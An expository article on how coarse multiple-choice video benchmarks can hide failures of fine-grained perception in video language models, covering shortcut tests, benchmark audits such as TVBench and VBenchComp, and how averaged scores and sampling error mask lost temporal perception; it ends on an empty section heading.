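# How coarse multiple-choice video benchmarks can hide failures of fine-grained perception in video language models

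## How video language models are built and how multiple-choice benchmarks grade them

A video language model is a language model that takes in text and video frames, which are turned into tokens, and answers in text. It can describe a clip, answer a question about it or find when something happens. Researchers compare these models mostly with multiple-choice tests. The model gets a video, a question and a few options, and its score is the share of questions it answers correctly. These scores are easy to compute and rank.

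It is less clear how much a high score proves about perception. Someone who has never watched a particular kitchen video can still guess that the person in it is chopping rather than welding. A model can make the same guess, and a correct guess doesn't show that it can tell chopping from peeling. This now matters in practice because engineers discard most of a video's tokens to reduce computation, a technique called token pruning, and rely largely on multiple-choice scores to check that no important information was lost.

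### One clip through a model

LLaVA-OneVision-7B, an open model with about seven billion parameters, is a convenient example because its design is simple and pruning researchers still experiment on it, though it is old by the standards of late 2026. *LLaVA-OneVision* (Li, Zhang and colleagues, 2024) describes its three parts: SigLIP, an image encoder that turns a picture into a grid of vectors; a projector, a small two-layer neural network; and Qwen-2, a language model already trained on text.

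If a model takes the usual 32 frames from an 80-second clip and spaces them evenly, the frames are 2.5 seconds apart. If a hand lifts a cup and puts it back between two of those frames, the action doesn't appear in the input, and later processing can't recover it. In an hour-long video, the gap between frames grows to almost two minutes.

The model resizes each frame to 384 by 384 pixels. SigLIP divides the frame into a 27 by 27 grid of patches and produces one vector per patch, 729 in all. The projector maps these vectors into the space in which Qwen-2 represents words, so the language model can process them much as it processes text. For video, bilinear interpolation then blends neighbouring vectors to shrink the grid to 14 by 14, which leaves 196 vectors per frame. These are the visual tokens, and each represents a patch of the frame somewhat larger than SigLIP's original patches.

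A clip of 32 frames at 196 tokens each takes 6,272 tokens, fewer than the maximum of 7,290 that the same model can use for a single high-resolution photograph. Li and colleagues deliberately used fewer tokens per frame to leave room for more frames, which earlier experiments had suggested was the better use of a fixed amount of computation.

SigLIP encodes each frame separately, so no visual token contains motion. One token may encode a hand close to a cup, and a token from an adjacent frame may encode the hand further away. The order of the frames determines whether the hand is reaching or withdrawing, and the language model has to infer this by comparing tokens across frames.

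The visual tokens then join the question in one long sequence. Kim, Kim and colleagues (2026), in *Sink-Token-Aware Pruning for Fine-Grained Video Understanding in Efficient Video LLMs*, put a typical question at about 20 text tokens, so the picture outweighs the words by roughly three hundred to one. The model writes its answer one token at a time. If X_v is the video, X_q the question and x_1, …, x_L the tokens of the answer, the probability of the whole answer is

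p(x_1, …, x_L | X_v, X_q) = ∏ p(x_i | X_v, X_q, x_1, …, x_(i−1)),

where the product runs over i from 1 to L. The video appears in every factor, but nothing in the formula forces it to make a difference. If the question by itself makes one answer very likely, the model can produce that answer whatever the frames show. This expectation from text alone is the model's language prior, and Qwen-2 brought a large stock of such expectations with it from its training on text.

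Other models mostly keep this design but change the number of frames and tokens. *Tango* (2026), another pruning paper, runs the related LLaVA-Video-7B on 64 frames with 182 tokens each. In May 2026, *LLaVA-OneVision-2* (2026) introduced a larger change, a model that can also take its tokens from the compressed video stream. Compression software uses more bits where the picture changes, and the model assigns more visual tokens there too. On temporal grounding, the task of locating when something happens, the model scored 9.7 points higher with this input than with ordinary frame sampling, so some of what models miss is due to how the frames were chosen.

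### From a question to a score

A multiple-choice item consists of a video, a question, one right answer and several wrong options, called distractors. *Breaking Down Video LLM Benchmarks* (Feng, Lai and colleagues, 2025) reproduces an item from the benchmark Video-MME: "What speed is displayed on the car dashboard in the video?" The options are 66, 55, 32 and 22 miles per hour. In *Video-MME* (Fu, Dai and colleagues, 2024), which introduced the benchmark, the model receives the frames, the question and the options, with an instruction to reply with a single letter. A program compares that letter with the answer key, and accuracy is the percentage of matches.

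Multiple-choice benchmarks grade only the letter a model picks. If a question asks how fast a vehicle is going, a model that finds the dashboard and reads the digits earns a point, but so does a model that guesses the most plausible-sounding speed and happens to be right.

The method used to collect the letter can also change the score. *MVBench* (Li, Wang and colleagues, 2024) tested an early model, VideoChat, which scored 22.8% when a program searched its free replies for an option. It scored 35.5% when the prompt ended with "Best option:" and an opening bracket, which led the model to write a letter next. The model's visual ability was the same in both tests. The difference was only one point for VideoChat2, the team's own model, which already followed instructions well, so the problem mainly affects results from older models or those that follow instructions poorly.

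Chance level is the score expected from guessing, which is 25% with four options and 20% with five. Guessing can also contribute to scores above this level. Suppose a model reliably answers a fraction k of the questions correctly and picks uniformly at random on the rest. With chance level c, its expected score is s = k + (1 − k)c, so k = (s − c)/(1 − c). Kim and colleagues measured a score of 48.6% for LLaVA-OneVision-7B on the long videos of Video-MME. Under these assumptions, with c = 25%, that score corresponds to reliably answering 31.5% of the questions and guessing on the rest.

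The correction is generous to models because it assumes that they guess evenly among all the options. If the wording of a four-option question lets a model rule out two of the three distractors, it will guess correctly half the time, so the real chance level is 50% rather than the published 25%. A benchmark's quality therefore depends on its distractors, and the methods for producing them differ widely among the main benchmarks.

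### Six benchmarks in common use

Six benchmarks recur in this literature. Kim and colleagues used five of them in April 2026. *PURA* (Sun, Yuan and colleagues, 2026), a pruning paper from November, also used five, including four of the same ones.

ChatGPT and fixed templates generated most of MVBench from the annotations of 11 public video datasets. The benchmark has 20 tasks of 200 questions each, such as naming the direction in which an object moves or telling an action from its opposite. The tasks were chosen so that a single frame should not be enough to answer the questions. The options for each question were also checked for similar length, since a longer option is often the right one.

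For Video-MME, researchers in the field watched 900 YouTube videos and wrote three questions for each, 2,700 in total. A second person reviewed every item. The videos are divided equally into short, medium and long groups.

For *NExT-QA*, Xiao, Shang and colleagues (2021) employed 100 undergraduates over a year to write questions and answers about everyday videos, about half of them on why or how something happened. To create the wrong options for each question, a program found the 50 most similar questions in the set, took their answers as candidates, removed those too close to the right answer or too far from it, and drew four. People then checked the results by hand. Xiao and colleagues warned that multiple choice weakens the test of reasoning because a model can learn what separates right options from wrong ones, especially when the wrong ones are not challenging enough, so they also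 set an open-ended version of the task.

EgoSchema (Mangalam, Akshulakov and Malik, 2023) uses three-minute clips filmed from the camera wearer's point of view. Language models wrote the questions, answers and distractors from people's written narrations of the clips, without seeing the video. Human curators discarded roughly three quarters or more of the output in the first round alone, and people score about 76% on what was left. Mangalam and colleagues also proposed measuring difficulty by certificate length, which is the total duration of the passages a person must watch to be sure that the marked answer is correct. The median certificate length is about 100 seconds for EgoSchema, and certificates for the long videos in Video-MME reach about 15 minutes. Certificate length doesn't measure how closely a person has to look, and a question about the general drift of a long scene can have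 a very long certificate.

Trained annotators wrote the 6,678 questions in *LongVideoBench* (Wu, Li and colleagues, 2024), with three or four distractors for each. They first described a particular moment in the video and then asked about it, for instance what has changed about a woman's backpack once she comes down from a hill. The model receives the subtitles along with the frames. Of the six formats, this one comes closest to requiring detail by design.

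The last, *MLVU* (2025), focuses on long videos and has 3,102 questions, some of them open-ended. Its multiple-choice questions have four options in the development set and six in the test set, which makes the test set harder, according to the paper's supplement.

The table lists the formats alongside the scores of two open models, both run with all their visual tokens. The LLaVA-OneVision-7B scores come from Kim and colleagues, who used 32 frames. The scores for Qwen3-VL-8B, a more recent model, come from Sun and colleagues, who used 64 frames.

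| Benchmark | Length of videos | Options | Chance level | LLaVA-OneVision-7B | Qwen3-VL-8B |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| MVBench | mostly 5 to 35 seconds | 3 to 5 | 27.3% | 58.5% | 69.2% |
| Video-MME | 11 seconds to 1 hour | 4 | 25% | 58.7% | 66.9% |
| NExT-QA | 44 seconds on average | 5 | 20% | 79.6% | – |
| EgoSchema | 3 minutes | 5 | 20% | – | 70.1% |
| LongVideoBench | 8 seconds to 1 hour | 4 or 5 | 20 to 25% | 54.2% | 62.8% |
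| MLVU | 15.5 minutes on average | 4 or 6 | 25% or 16.7% | 64.7% | 68.9% |

Video-MME scores have risen quickly. When the benchmark appeared in May 2024, Google's Gemini 1.5 Pro had the best result from frames alone, at 75.0%, and the best open model, the 34-billion-parameter VILA-1.5, reached 59.0%. Qwen3-VL-8B, which is about a quarter of VILA's size, scored 66.9% in results published in November 2026. It is a small model that researchers can inspect and modify, but it is not the state of the art for late 2026.

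Models with similar average scores can also differ widely on particular skills. Across 18 video tasks, the eight-billion-parameter version of *LLaVA-OneVision-2* beats Qwen3-VL-8B by 4.3 points on average. On JumpScore, which tests whether a model can precisely locate events within fast, dense motion, it scores 74.9 and Qwen3-VL-8B scores 30.1. The average does not reveal this larger gap, though the gap's size should be discounted somewhat because the same team built the model and the test, and a codec-based model ought to do well on fast motion.

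### The argument in five premises

A coarse cue is information, such as the wording, a single frame or the general scene, that lets a model pick the right answer without perceiving the detail the question is meant to test. Fine-grained perception is the ability to tell apart videos or descriptions that differ only in a detail, such as which action happens, where it falls in the sequence, how it is done or who does it.

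Kim and colleagues criticize the standard way of testing token pruning. They argue that models can use language priors and coarse visual cues as shortcuts to the right option, which can hide damage to the model's understanding of the video.

1. Many benchmark questions can be answered from coarse cues.
2. Models do in fact answer them that way.
3. The score therefore barely moves when a model fails to perceive fine detail.
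4. The same models do much worse on tests where coarse cues are no help.
5. A method that researchers approved on coarse tests may therefore have destroyed detail without anyone noticing.

The sections that follow test each premise.

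## Coarse cues: how a question can be answered without seeing the detail

Whether a cue counts as coarse depends on the question. A model can answer "Is there a pool?" from a single frame that shows one. The same frame is a coarse cue for "What is the athlete doing?", because it makes diving the likely answer whatever the athlete does. The cues researchers have found in video benchmarks differ mainly in how much of the video a model must see to use them.

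### From wording to unordered frames

Some questions can be answered from the text alone. In one MVBench item, the question is "What unique action did the dog undertake that was entertaining?" and the distractors describe a cat, a bird and a child, so only the right option mentions a dog. Cores, Dorkenwald and colleagues collected many such items in *Lost in Time* (2024), an audit of MVBench and NExT-QA. They blame part of the problem on ChatGPT, which wrote distractors that make no sense ("remove something into something") or are never right ("not sure").

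A model can sometimes find the right answer from the options alone, without the video or the question. Song, Xu and colleagues (2026), in *Video-Index*, ran shortcut tests on 115 multiple-choice video benchmarks. In one test, Claude Opus 5 saw only the answer options and beat chance by a statistically significant margin on 78 of the benchmarks. The options raised accuracy by as much as 63 points.

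World knowledge can also give away the answer. In an MVBench item about a television series, the right option consists of character names from *House*, and a model can pick it without any video input if its training data covered the show.

When one answer is correct more often than the others, a model can gain points by favoring it without using the video. In MVBench's action-counting task, the right answer is "3" for 90 of 200 questions. GPT-4o, given only the text, answered "3" 88 times and scored 44.0%. With the video it scored 43.5%. Always answering "3" would have scored 45%, higher than either result.

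Other cues are visual. A single frame often shows the setting, the objects and a person's posture, which is enough to answer many questions about what someone is doing. It can also be enough for counting, if all the items appear in that frame.

An unordered set of frames gives a model more information than a single frame, but doesn't show the sequence. In *What Does a Temporal Benchmark Score Measure?*, Rahman (2026) tested two families of open models, Molmo2 and Qwen3-VL, on the speed questions in TempCompass, a benchmark of short clips. Both scored 11 points higher with the full video than with one frame. Shuffling the frames lowered Molmo2's score by only 5 points and Qwen3-VL's by 1, so most of the gain didn't depend on frame order.

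### Why the distractors matter more than the topic

A task's name is a poor guide to how closely a model has to look. On MVBench's Fine-grained Action task, GPT-4o scored 49.0% from one random frame and 51.0% from the video. A model only needs to perceive enough to reject the wrong options, so the detail it needs depends on how those options differ from the right one.

Suppose an item has k options and a cue rules out e of the distractors. If the model guesses evenly among the remaining options, it succeeds with probability

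P = 1/(k − e).

With four options, a model that guesses among those it hasn't ruled out has an expected accuracy of 25% without any cue, 33% after ruling out one distractor, 50% after two and 100% after three. The first elimination adds about 8 points and the third adds 50. If the cue can't rule out one of the distractors, expected accuracy is therefore at most 50%, however implausible the other two are.

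Consider a clip that moves from a kitchen to a street, with a question about how the scene changes. An easy version of the item has these options:

- from the kitchen to the street (right)
- from the kitchen to a garden
- from an office to a gym
- from a beach to a hotel

One frame of the kitchen rules out the last two options, so e = 2 and a guess between the other two is right half the time. A frame of the street also rules out the garden option, so e = 3 and the model can pick the correct answer without knowing which frame came first.

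A hard version keeps the clip, the question and the right answer but has only one distractor, "from the street to the kitchen". The same two frames can't rule it out if their order is unknown, and neither could a hundred frames. With k = 2 and e = 0, P is 50%, the chance level. Having fewer options makes the hard version easier to guess blindly, but a model can't do better than guess unless it perceives the order of the scenes.

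### Blind, single-frame and shuffled-frame tests

Researchers look for coarse cues by withholding part of the input and measuring how much of the score survives. A blind test withholds the video. A single-frame test supplies one frame, and a shuffled-frame test supplies all of them in random order. If A is accuracy under each condition, the usual measures are simple differences:

- blind gap = A(blind) − 1/k
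- visual gain = A(video) − A(blind)
- multi-frame gain = A(video) − A(one frame)
- order gain = A(video) − A(shuffled)

The first two come from *From Accuracy to Visual Dependence* (2026), an audit of questions about traffic videos, and the other two from Rahman.

A high blind score shows that the model tested can answer from the text alone. A low score is weaker evidence that the text contains no cues, because a better model might still find one. On *SuperMemory-VQA* (2026), a benchmark of memory for first-person recordings, Qwen3-8B scored 23.8% blind, where chance is 25%. *EGOSTREAM* (2026), also built on first-person video, reports a blind average of 25.4%, close to chance, but this average hides a score of 34.6% on questions about social situations. Song and colleagues ran blind tests with stronger models, Claude Opus 5 and Gemini 3.5 Flash. On four benchmarks, the better of the two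 scored higher without the video than Gemini 3.5 Flash did with it.

The outcome of a single-frame test depends on which frame is used. A random frame may be blurred or may miss the event, which makes the benchmark look more demanding than it is. The opening frame can make questions about order look less demanding than they are, since it shows which event came first.

Shuffling is the hardest of the three tests to interpret. If the score doesn't fall, either the questions don't depend on order or the model doesn't register order. Hradil and Sánchez Villegas (2026), in *What's the Catch?*, tested the second possibility. They swapped two neighbouring frames in short sequences, such as a dive or a stretch of driving, and asked five open models whether the sequence contained an anomaly. No model exceeded 57.4% on any of the four datasets in the main test, where guessing gives 50%. People scored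 between 75% and 92% on a smaller sample. The models detected random noise replacing a whole frame with up to 99.6% accuracy, so they were processing the sequence. However, swapping two neighbours is a much smaller disturbance than a full shuffle, and a model could miss it and still register the rough order of events.

If the score falls instead, the model used the frame order, but the test doesn't show where it got that order from. Each frame's tokens carry a position index, a number marking their place in the sequence. When Rahman left the frames in order and scrambled only these indices, Molmo2 lost nearly as much accuracy as it did when the frames themselves were shuffled, while Qwen3-VL lost just 3 to 6 points. Molmo2 depends mostly on the indices and Qwen3-VL mostly on the sequence of images, a difference the shuffled-frame test doesn't show.

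### The atemporal probe of 2022

The worry that video benchmarks don't require video predates today's models. Buch, Eyzaguirre and colleagues (2022) thought that testing with random frames understated how well questions could be answered from a single image, so in *Revisiting the "Video" in Video-Language Understanding* they built the atemporal probe, a model that finds a good frame.

The probe takes a handful of frames from a video in shuffled order. CLIP, a model that maps images and text into a shared space, turns each frame into a vector. A small transformer with at most three layers then uses these vectors and the question to select exactly one frame, without information about when each frame occurred. The probe's answer is the option whose text lies closest to the selected frame in CLIP's space. Training changes only the transformer, not CLIP, so the answer can contain no more visual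 information than CLIP extracts from one frame.

On MSR-VTT-MC, where a model picks the right description of a short clip, the probe scored 93.2% by choosing one frame out of 16, while the best video model in the comparison scored 92.1%. On How2QA, a set of questions about instructional videos, the probe scored 65.1%, compared with 60.9% for the best video model and 50.1% for CLIP with an ordinary single frame. The 15-point gap between the probe and CLIP shows how far a random-frame test can underestimate the share of questions that can be answered from a single frame.

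NExT-QA was a slightly better test. The probe scored 49.2% on it, just behind a video model at 50.4%. Buch and colleagues then used an ensemble of probes to pick out the questions that single frames couldn't answer. On this hard subset the probe scored 20.2%, about chance level. This low score was almost guaranteed, because the subset was defined by the probes' own failures. A video model's score of 44.1% on the same questions is more informative. It shows that NExT-QA did contain questions where watching the video helped, but the easier ones had hidden the difference between the two models.

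### The TVBench audit and its repair

By 2024 the models were far stronger, and Cores and colleagues repeated the test on them. On four MVBench tasks (fine-grained action, fine-grained pose, scene transition and episodic reasoning), GPT-4o scored 62.8% from one random frame, 67.5% from shuffled video and 65.8% from video in the right order, compared with 23.8% for chance.

They tested Tarsier-34B, one of the best open video models of the time, under all the conditions on MVBench, NExT-QA and TVBench, the benchmark they built in response. The scores are percentages.

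| Input to Tarsier-34B | MVBench | NExT-QA | TVBench |
|---|---|---|---|
| Chance level | 27.3 | 20.0 | 33.3 |
| Text only | 35.7 | 47.6 | 34.4 |
| One random frame | 45.1 | 71.3 | 35.0 |
| Shuffled video | 61.2 | 78.5 | 38.0 |
| Reversed video | 67.7 | 77.6 | 27.2 |
| Video in order | 67.6 | 79.0 | 55.5 |

The case against NExT-QA is strong. Tarsier came within 8 points of its full score when given one random frame, and shuffling the frames lowered its score by half a point. MVBench is less clear-cut than the four-task result suggests. Over all 20 tasks, seeing the video instead of one frame raised GPT-4o's score by 1.3 points but Tarsier's by 22.5. Seeing more than one frame evidently does help, and GPT-4o's flat scores partly reflect how little it used the extra frames. Tarsier's gap may be somewhat inflated, since it had trained on five times as much video as image data and may handle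 single images badly. Reversing the frame order in MVBench, however, made no difference to Tarsier's score.

TVBench repairs these faults mainly by changing the distractors. Scene-transition questions keep their right answer, and the only distractor is the same transition reversed, as in the kitchen example. For "What did the person do first?", both options are actions that occur in the clip. When the action is putting on a jacket, the distractor is taking it off. For object counting, the model must count the objects that are moving when the video begins, and the benchmark includes only clips where ignoring that condition gives a wrong count.

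TVBench replaces MVBench's chatty questions with short templates. One MVBench question was about an entertaining dog. In the TVBench version, the model has to say whether the amusing part of the video is the beginning, the middle, the end or the whole of it. Six of the ten tasks use a fixed set of options, with the correct answers balanced across them. TVBench also drops tasks that depend on knowing a television show. People still find the questions easy, with 14 annotators averaging 94.8% on a sample of 400 videos.

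Every text-only model in the audit scored within 1.4 points of chance on TVBench, and no model given a single frame beat chance by more than 3 points. Many of the video models were hardly better. VideoChat2, which scored 51.0% on MVBench, scored 35.0% on TVBench.

Tarsier scored 27.2% on reversed TVBench videos, which is below chance. On questions about which way an object moves, its accuracy fell to 4.3%, whereas a model that ignored order would have stayed near the 25% expected from guessing. Tarsier's answers matched the reversed motion, which the answer key counted as wrong. The same model lost no accuracy on reversed MVBench videos. Since it could detect order when the options required it, the MVBench result was due to questions that could be answered without using order.

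Newer models do considerably better on TVBench. Rahman tested Molmo2-4B, an open model from 2026 with four billion parameters, on nine of the ten tasks. It averaged 66.2%, compared with 31.5% for chance. On the same nine tasks, Tarsier-34B averaged 52.3% in 2024, and humans averaged 94.2%. Molmo2-4B fell to 35.5% with a single frame and 38.5% with shuffled frames, so most of its margin over chance depends on seeing several frames in order. Qwen3-VL-8B scored 55.2%, averaged over questions instead of tasks. The old shortcuts still fail on the repaired benchmark, and even small models have learned a good part of the skill it tests.

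*TimeBlind* (2026), whose test consists of paired items, shows the same pattern in a stronger model. GPT-5 answered 77.3% of the test's questions correctly when given the video, but close to 50%, the rate expected from guessing, when given no video, a single frame or shuffled frames.

### How many benchmarks have the problem

The argument's first premise is that coarse cues can answer many benchmark questions. MVBench and NExT-QA are only two benchmarks, and the audit by Song and colleagues gives a much broader picture. They say that a benchmark breaks when some shortcut comes within 5 points of the accuracy that Gemini 3.5 Flash reaches with the normal video input. They applied the shortcuts in order, from the least information to the most:

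| What the shortcut uses | Benchmarks that break at this step |
|---|---|
| Options only | 17 |
| Question and options | 13 |
| Answers to other questions in the benchmark | 5 |
| One frame, or captions of the frames | 27 |
| Shuffled frames, or a tenth of the video | 15 |
| None of these | 38 |

Of the 115 benchmarks, 35 fail before the model sees any frames, and 77 fail at least one step. In the last step, the model sees the frames out of order. On the 51 benchmarks with complete results for that step, models kept a median of 96% of their accuracy.

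The share of benchmarks that could be solved without any visual input rose from 19% among those released up to 2024 to 34% among those from 2025 and 2026. Song and colleagues suspect this is because language models now write many of the questions, though they didn't test this explanation. It would fit what happened with ChatGPT and MVBench.

Some of these breaks are weaker evidence of shortcuts than the totals suggest. A benchmark can break because it is so hard that Gemini 3.5 Flash barely beats chance with the video, so any shortcut will come close to that score. This accounts for a number of the options-only breaks. Captions are also a generous shortcut because they can contain a lot of visual detail. A captioning model described each of 32 frames, and Claude Opus 5 answered from the descriptions. Captions came within 5 points of the full score on 23 of the 78 benchmarks with complete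 results for that step, while a single frame did so on only 8.

The first premise holds for a large share of benchmarks, but not all, so we can't assume it holds for a particular benchmark without running the tests. The evidence is strongest for cues in the text.

### Whether models that see the video still rely on the cues

The second premise, that models actually answer this way, is harder to establish. A model that gets the dog question right with the video available may have used the fact that only one option mentions a dog, the footage of the dog jumping, or both. A blind test shows that the text would have been enough, but not that the model didn't use the video.

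*From Accuracy to Visual Dependence* tries to settle this for each question separately. It measures how much the probability that a model assigns to the right answer rises when the model is given the video. It then averages this difference over several models and divides by 1 − 1/k. A positive result means that the video moved the models towards the right answer on average. A result near zero is ambiguous, because a model that is already 97% sure of the right answer from the text can gain at most 3 percentage points from the video, even if it sees every detail.

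Cores and colleagues offer agreement figures as evidence that Tarsier-34B relies on coarse cues, but the figures are weak evidence. Comparing the model's correct answers on MVBench, they found 91.0% agreement between one frame and the video, 93.9% between shuffled and ordered video, and 85.3% between text alone and the video. Tarsier got 45.1% of all MVBench questions right from one frame and 67.6% from the video, so at most two thirds of its correct video answers could also have been correct from one frame. The 91.0% can therefore only be the share of its correct single-frame answers that stayed correct with the video. A model with perfect perception would score 100% on that measure, because it would get every question right from the video.

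Judging by the same numbers, the video even seems to have helped considerably. If the 91.0% covers all 20 tasks, Tarsier answered about 41% of the questions correctly both with and without the video, and another 27% correctly only with it. Agreement between wrong answers would be more useful, because a model that makes the same mistake with and without the video is probably following the same cue.

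Changing which character a question asks about gives better evidence. In *Do Video-LLMs Actually Watch?*, Al-Ratrout, Sharmin and colleagues (2026) used questions about the order in which a named character changes outfits during a television episode. They replaced the name with another main character's and kept the video and the five options the same. Different characters usually wear different clothes, so a model that follows the named person should usually change its answer. Three open models of seven to eight billion parameters changed their answers in only 4% to 31% of cases, depending on the model and the show.

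The models did use the video. InternVL2-8B scored 38.0% on questions about *The Big Bang Theory* with the video and 18.6% with black frames, where chance is 20%. When a character's name was replaced with that of a character of a different gender, it changed its answer in 40.0% of cases, compared with 11.9% when the gender stayed the same. The corresponding figures for Qwen2.5-VL-7B were 43.1% and 16.9%. Most likely, the models used the frames to find out which outfits appear, and perhaps whether a man or a woman wears them, without connecting the clothes to a particular person. Increasing the number of frames from 16 to 32 raised Qwen's accuracy from 37.2% to 46.0% but left its sensitivity to the name about the same.

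The test has two problems. First, the new character's outfits may not appear among the options. The best answer would then be "I don't know", which every question offered but the models rarely chose, so a model could track people correctly and still stick with the letter it first chose. Second, some models favour particular letters. LLaVA-NeXT-Video-7B answered A about 70% of the time, and its low sensitivity probably reflects that habit more than its perception. But neither problem explains why a change of gender matters so much more than a change of person. That gap is the study's best evidence that the models rely on a coarse visual cue.

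This evidence comes from small models from 2024 and 2025 with modest scores. Gemini 2.5 Flash scored 61.2% on the same questions, but Al-Ratrout and colleagues ran out of budget after testing it on 23 name swaps, too few to tell whether it works the same way.

Newer and larger models seem to depend less on such cues. Song and colleagues assembled 840 of the hardest questions left over from their audit. Nine small open models scored between 9.4% and 19.0% on them, partly because the screening had removed questions that two small Qwen3-VL models could answer. Claude Opus 5 scored 56.8% with the video and 21.3% without it. GPT-6 Astra, with tools for extracting and inspecting frames, scored 79.3%, compared with 55.0% for human volunteers. The second premise is therefore better supported for small open models than for the best models of late 2026. Researchers usually test token pruning on those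 small models.

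## How an average score conceals a specific failure

The argument's third premise is that a benchmark score barely moves when a model fails to perceive fine detail. This is partly a matter of arithmetic, because the overall score is an average over questions that test different things. If a benchmark has m types of question, and a model answers a fraction s_j of type j correctly, its overall score is

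S = w_1 s_1 + w_2 s_2 + … + w_m s_m,

where w_j is type j's share of the questions. When accuracy on one type changes by Δ, the overall score changes by w_j Δ. A 30-point loss on a tenth of the questions therefore costs 3 points.

The formula needs the shares, and Feng and colleagues, a team at Apple, estimated them for seven benchmarks. Their procedure, VBenchComp, sorts questions by how GPT-4o and Gemini 1.5 Pro answer them:

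1. Both models get the question and options without the video. If both answer correctly, the question is answerable from text.
2. On the remaining questions, the models see the frames in order and then in two random orders. If both models are right every time, the question is answerable from shuffled frames.
3. If either model is right with the frames in order but wrong after shuffling, the question is order-dependent.
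4. Everything else goes under "other". This includes questions that neither model could answer, some of which need the soundtrack or are badly written.

### A worked example on Video-MME

Feng and colleagues ran LLaVA-Video-7B on Video-MME and reported its accuracy on each question type. Multiplying a type's accuracy by its share of the questions gives the points it contributes to the overall score.

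| Question type | Share of questions | Accuracy | Points contributed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Answerable from text | 31.15% | 79.3% | 24.7 |
| Answerable from shuffled frames | 30.00% | 82.0% | 24.6 |
| Order-dependent | 13.74% | 42.6% | 5.9 |
| Other | 25.11% | 34.7% | 8.7 |
| All | 100% | 63.9% | 63.9 |

Suppose a change to the model destroys its perception of order, so that it can only guess on the order-dependent questions. Its accuracy on them falls to 25%, a loss of 17.6 points, but the overall score falls by only 0.1374 × 17.6 = 2.4 points, to 61.5%. A drop from 79.3% to 71.5% on the text questions would lower the overall score by the same amount, so we can't tell from that score which of the two happened.

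Some of the "other" questions may depend on order too. If accuracy on all of them also fell to chance, the total loss would be 4.9 points.

If a model loses the ability to perceive order, the drop in its benchmark score depends on the benchmark's share of order-dependent questions and on how far above chance the model originally scored.

| Benchmark | Order-dependent share | LLaVA-Video-7B on these questions | Overall loss if it can only guess |
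|---|---|---|---|
| Video-MME | 13.7% | 42.6% | 2.4 points |
| EgoSchema | 9.0% | 46.7% | 2.4 points |
| MLVU (four options) | 17.6% | 49.6% | 4.3 points |
| LongVideoBench | 17.6% | 49.8% | 4.4 to 5.2 points |
| NExT-QA | 8.8% | 73.7% | 4.7 points |

Even a high score can hide this failure. *Benchmark-Based Comparative Assessment of Publicly Benchmarked Indian Foundation Models* (2026) lists Kimi K3 as the highest-scoring model on Video-MME among those it surveys, at 90.0%. Based on the VBenchComp shares, a model could score 90.0% with only 27% of the order-dependent questions right, provided it got all the others right. A real model is unlikely to perform that unevenly, but the score alone doesn't rule it out.

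### Guessing and sampling error

The earlier correction for guessing, (score − chance)/(1 − chance), gives a model that only guesses a chance-corrected accuracy of zero. LLaVA-Video-7B's 42.6% on the order-dependent questions becomes 17.6/75, or 23.5%. The correction also makes tests with different numbers of options easier to compare, since a raw score of 50% becomes 0% with two options and 37.5% with five. *MuseBench* (2026), a benchmark about audiovisual art, applies it to each question separately because the number of options varies.

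The correction doesn't change the weights, however. In the worked example, chance-corrected accuracy on the order-dependent questions falls from 23.5% to zero, but the overall figure falls only from about 52% to 49%. *SITE* (2025), a benchmark of spatial intelligence, has a real example. Phi-3.5-Vision, a small open model, has a chance-corrected score of 21.8% overall, but 34.0% on one category and 3.3% on another, where it does little better than guessing.

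Sampling error can also hide a loss. Miller (2024), in *Adding Error Bars to Evals*, treats a benchmark's questions as a random sample of all the questions it might have contained. A score s on n questions then has a standard error of

√(s(1 − s)/n),

and a 95% confidence interval extends 1.96 standard errors on either side. For LLaVA-Video-7B's 63.9% on the 2,700 questions of Video-MME, the standard error is 0.9 points and the interval is ±1.8. On the 371 order-dependent questions, the standard error is 2.6 points and the interval is ±5.0.

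A researcher who has only the overall scores from before and after the damage would estimate the standard error of the difference at about 1.3 points. The 2.4-point loss would then not be statistically significant at the usual 5% level, even though the model has lost all perception of order.

Miller recommends comparing models question by question instead, which removes much of the noise. If the damaged model guesses on the order-dependent questions and answers the rest as before, about 119 right answers become wrong and 53 wrong answers become right. The standard error of the difference falls to about 0.5 points, so the 2.4-point loss is five standard errors from zero. But this comparison requires both models' individual answers, and a statistically significant loss can still look harmless.

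These standard errors are probably too small, because they assume that the questions are independent. Video-MME has three questions about each video, and a model that misreads a video may get all three wrong. Miller found that accounting for such groups tripled the standard error on a reading test with many questions per passage. Song and colleagues found that near-duplicates made up at least half of the questions in 63 of their 115 video benchmarks.

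### The case that the full score still ranks models

Many people use benchmarks only to choose between models, and the full score may be good enough for that. When Feng and colleagues removed the text-answerable and "other" questions, the model rankings stayed "highly consistent" with the originals. They say they removed nearly half of the questions, but by their own counts it was slightly more than half, and 56% on Video-MME.

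The paper plots the result without giving a correlation, but its published scores are enough to check it for six models with 7 or 72 billion parameters. On Video-MME, the six models stay in the same order after the removal. Even the order-dependent questions alone give almost the same ranking, except that two neighbouring pairs swap places, one over a difference of two questions and the other over three.

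The evidence for newer models is mixed. *WeMM-Video* (2026) compares two sets of six models on Video-MME and on *Video-MME-v2* (2026), a much harder successor with eight options per question. In the stronger set, which scores from 77.0% to 86.4% on Video-MME, the models rank in the same order on both benchmarks. In the other set, which scores from 67.6% to 78.5%, the top two swap places, and the model that comes last on Video-MME comes fourth on Video-MME-v2. Video-MME also compresses some differences between models. For example, Seed2.0-Mini leads Qwen3.5-Omni-Flash by 1.1 points on Video-MME and by 10.7 on Video-MME-v2.

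Rankings can stay similar even when far more questions are removed. *Evaluating Cross-Modal Reasoning Ability and Problem Characteristics with Multimodal Item Response Theory* (2026) added low-quality questions to image benchmarks and used a statistical method to select a small, informative subset. On one of these benchmarks, MMMU, 3% of the questions produced a ranking that had a correlation of 0.9 with the original.

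This is probably because models differ in general ability. A larger, better-trained model tends to do better on every type of question, so its overall score is a reasonable guide to its accuracy on each type.

Still, a stable ranking isn't evidence that VBenchComp removed the right questions. *Judging by the Cover* (2026) cleaned TruthfulQA, a test of whether language models repeat common falsehoods, by removing items whose surface wording gave away the answer. The ranking on the remaining 476 items correlated at 0.915 with the ranking on all 790. Rankings on random subsets of the same size correlated slightly more closely, at 0.961 on average. Almost any large subset would probably have preserved the video rankings as well, and Feng and colleagues didn't compare their subset with random ones.

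Some evidence suggests that model rankings do change on questions that depend on which frames a model sees. *TempCore* (Ok and Lee, 2025) gave eight small open models either the 32 frames most relevant to a question and its answer or the 32 least relevant, then separated the questions where this choice mattered (frame-sensitive questions) from the rest. On Video-MME, model rankings on the frame-sensitive questions had a correlation of only 0.44 with rankings on image benchmarks, compared with 0.78 for the other questions. Eight models are too few for a precise estimate, and on NExT-QA the two correlations were identical.

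### Why a stable ranking is not enough

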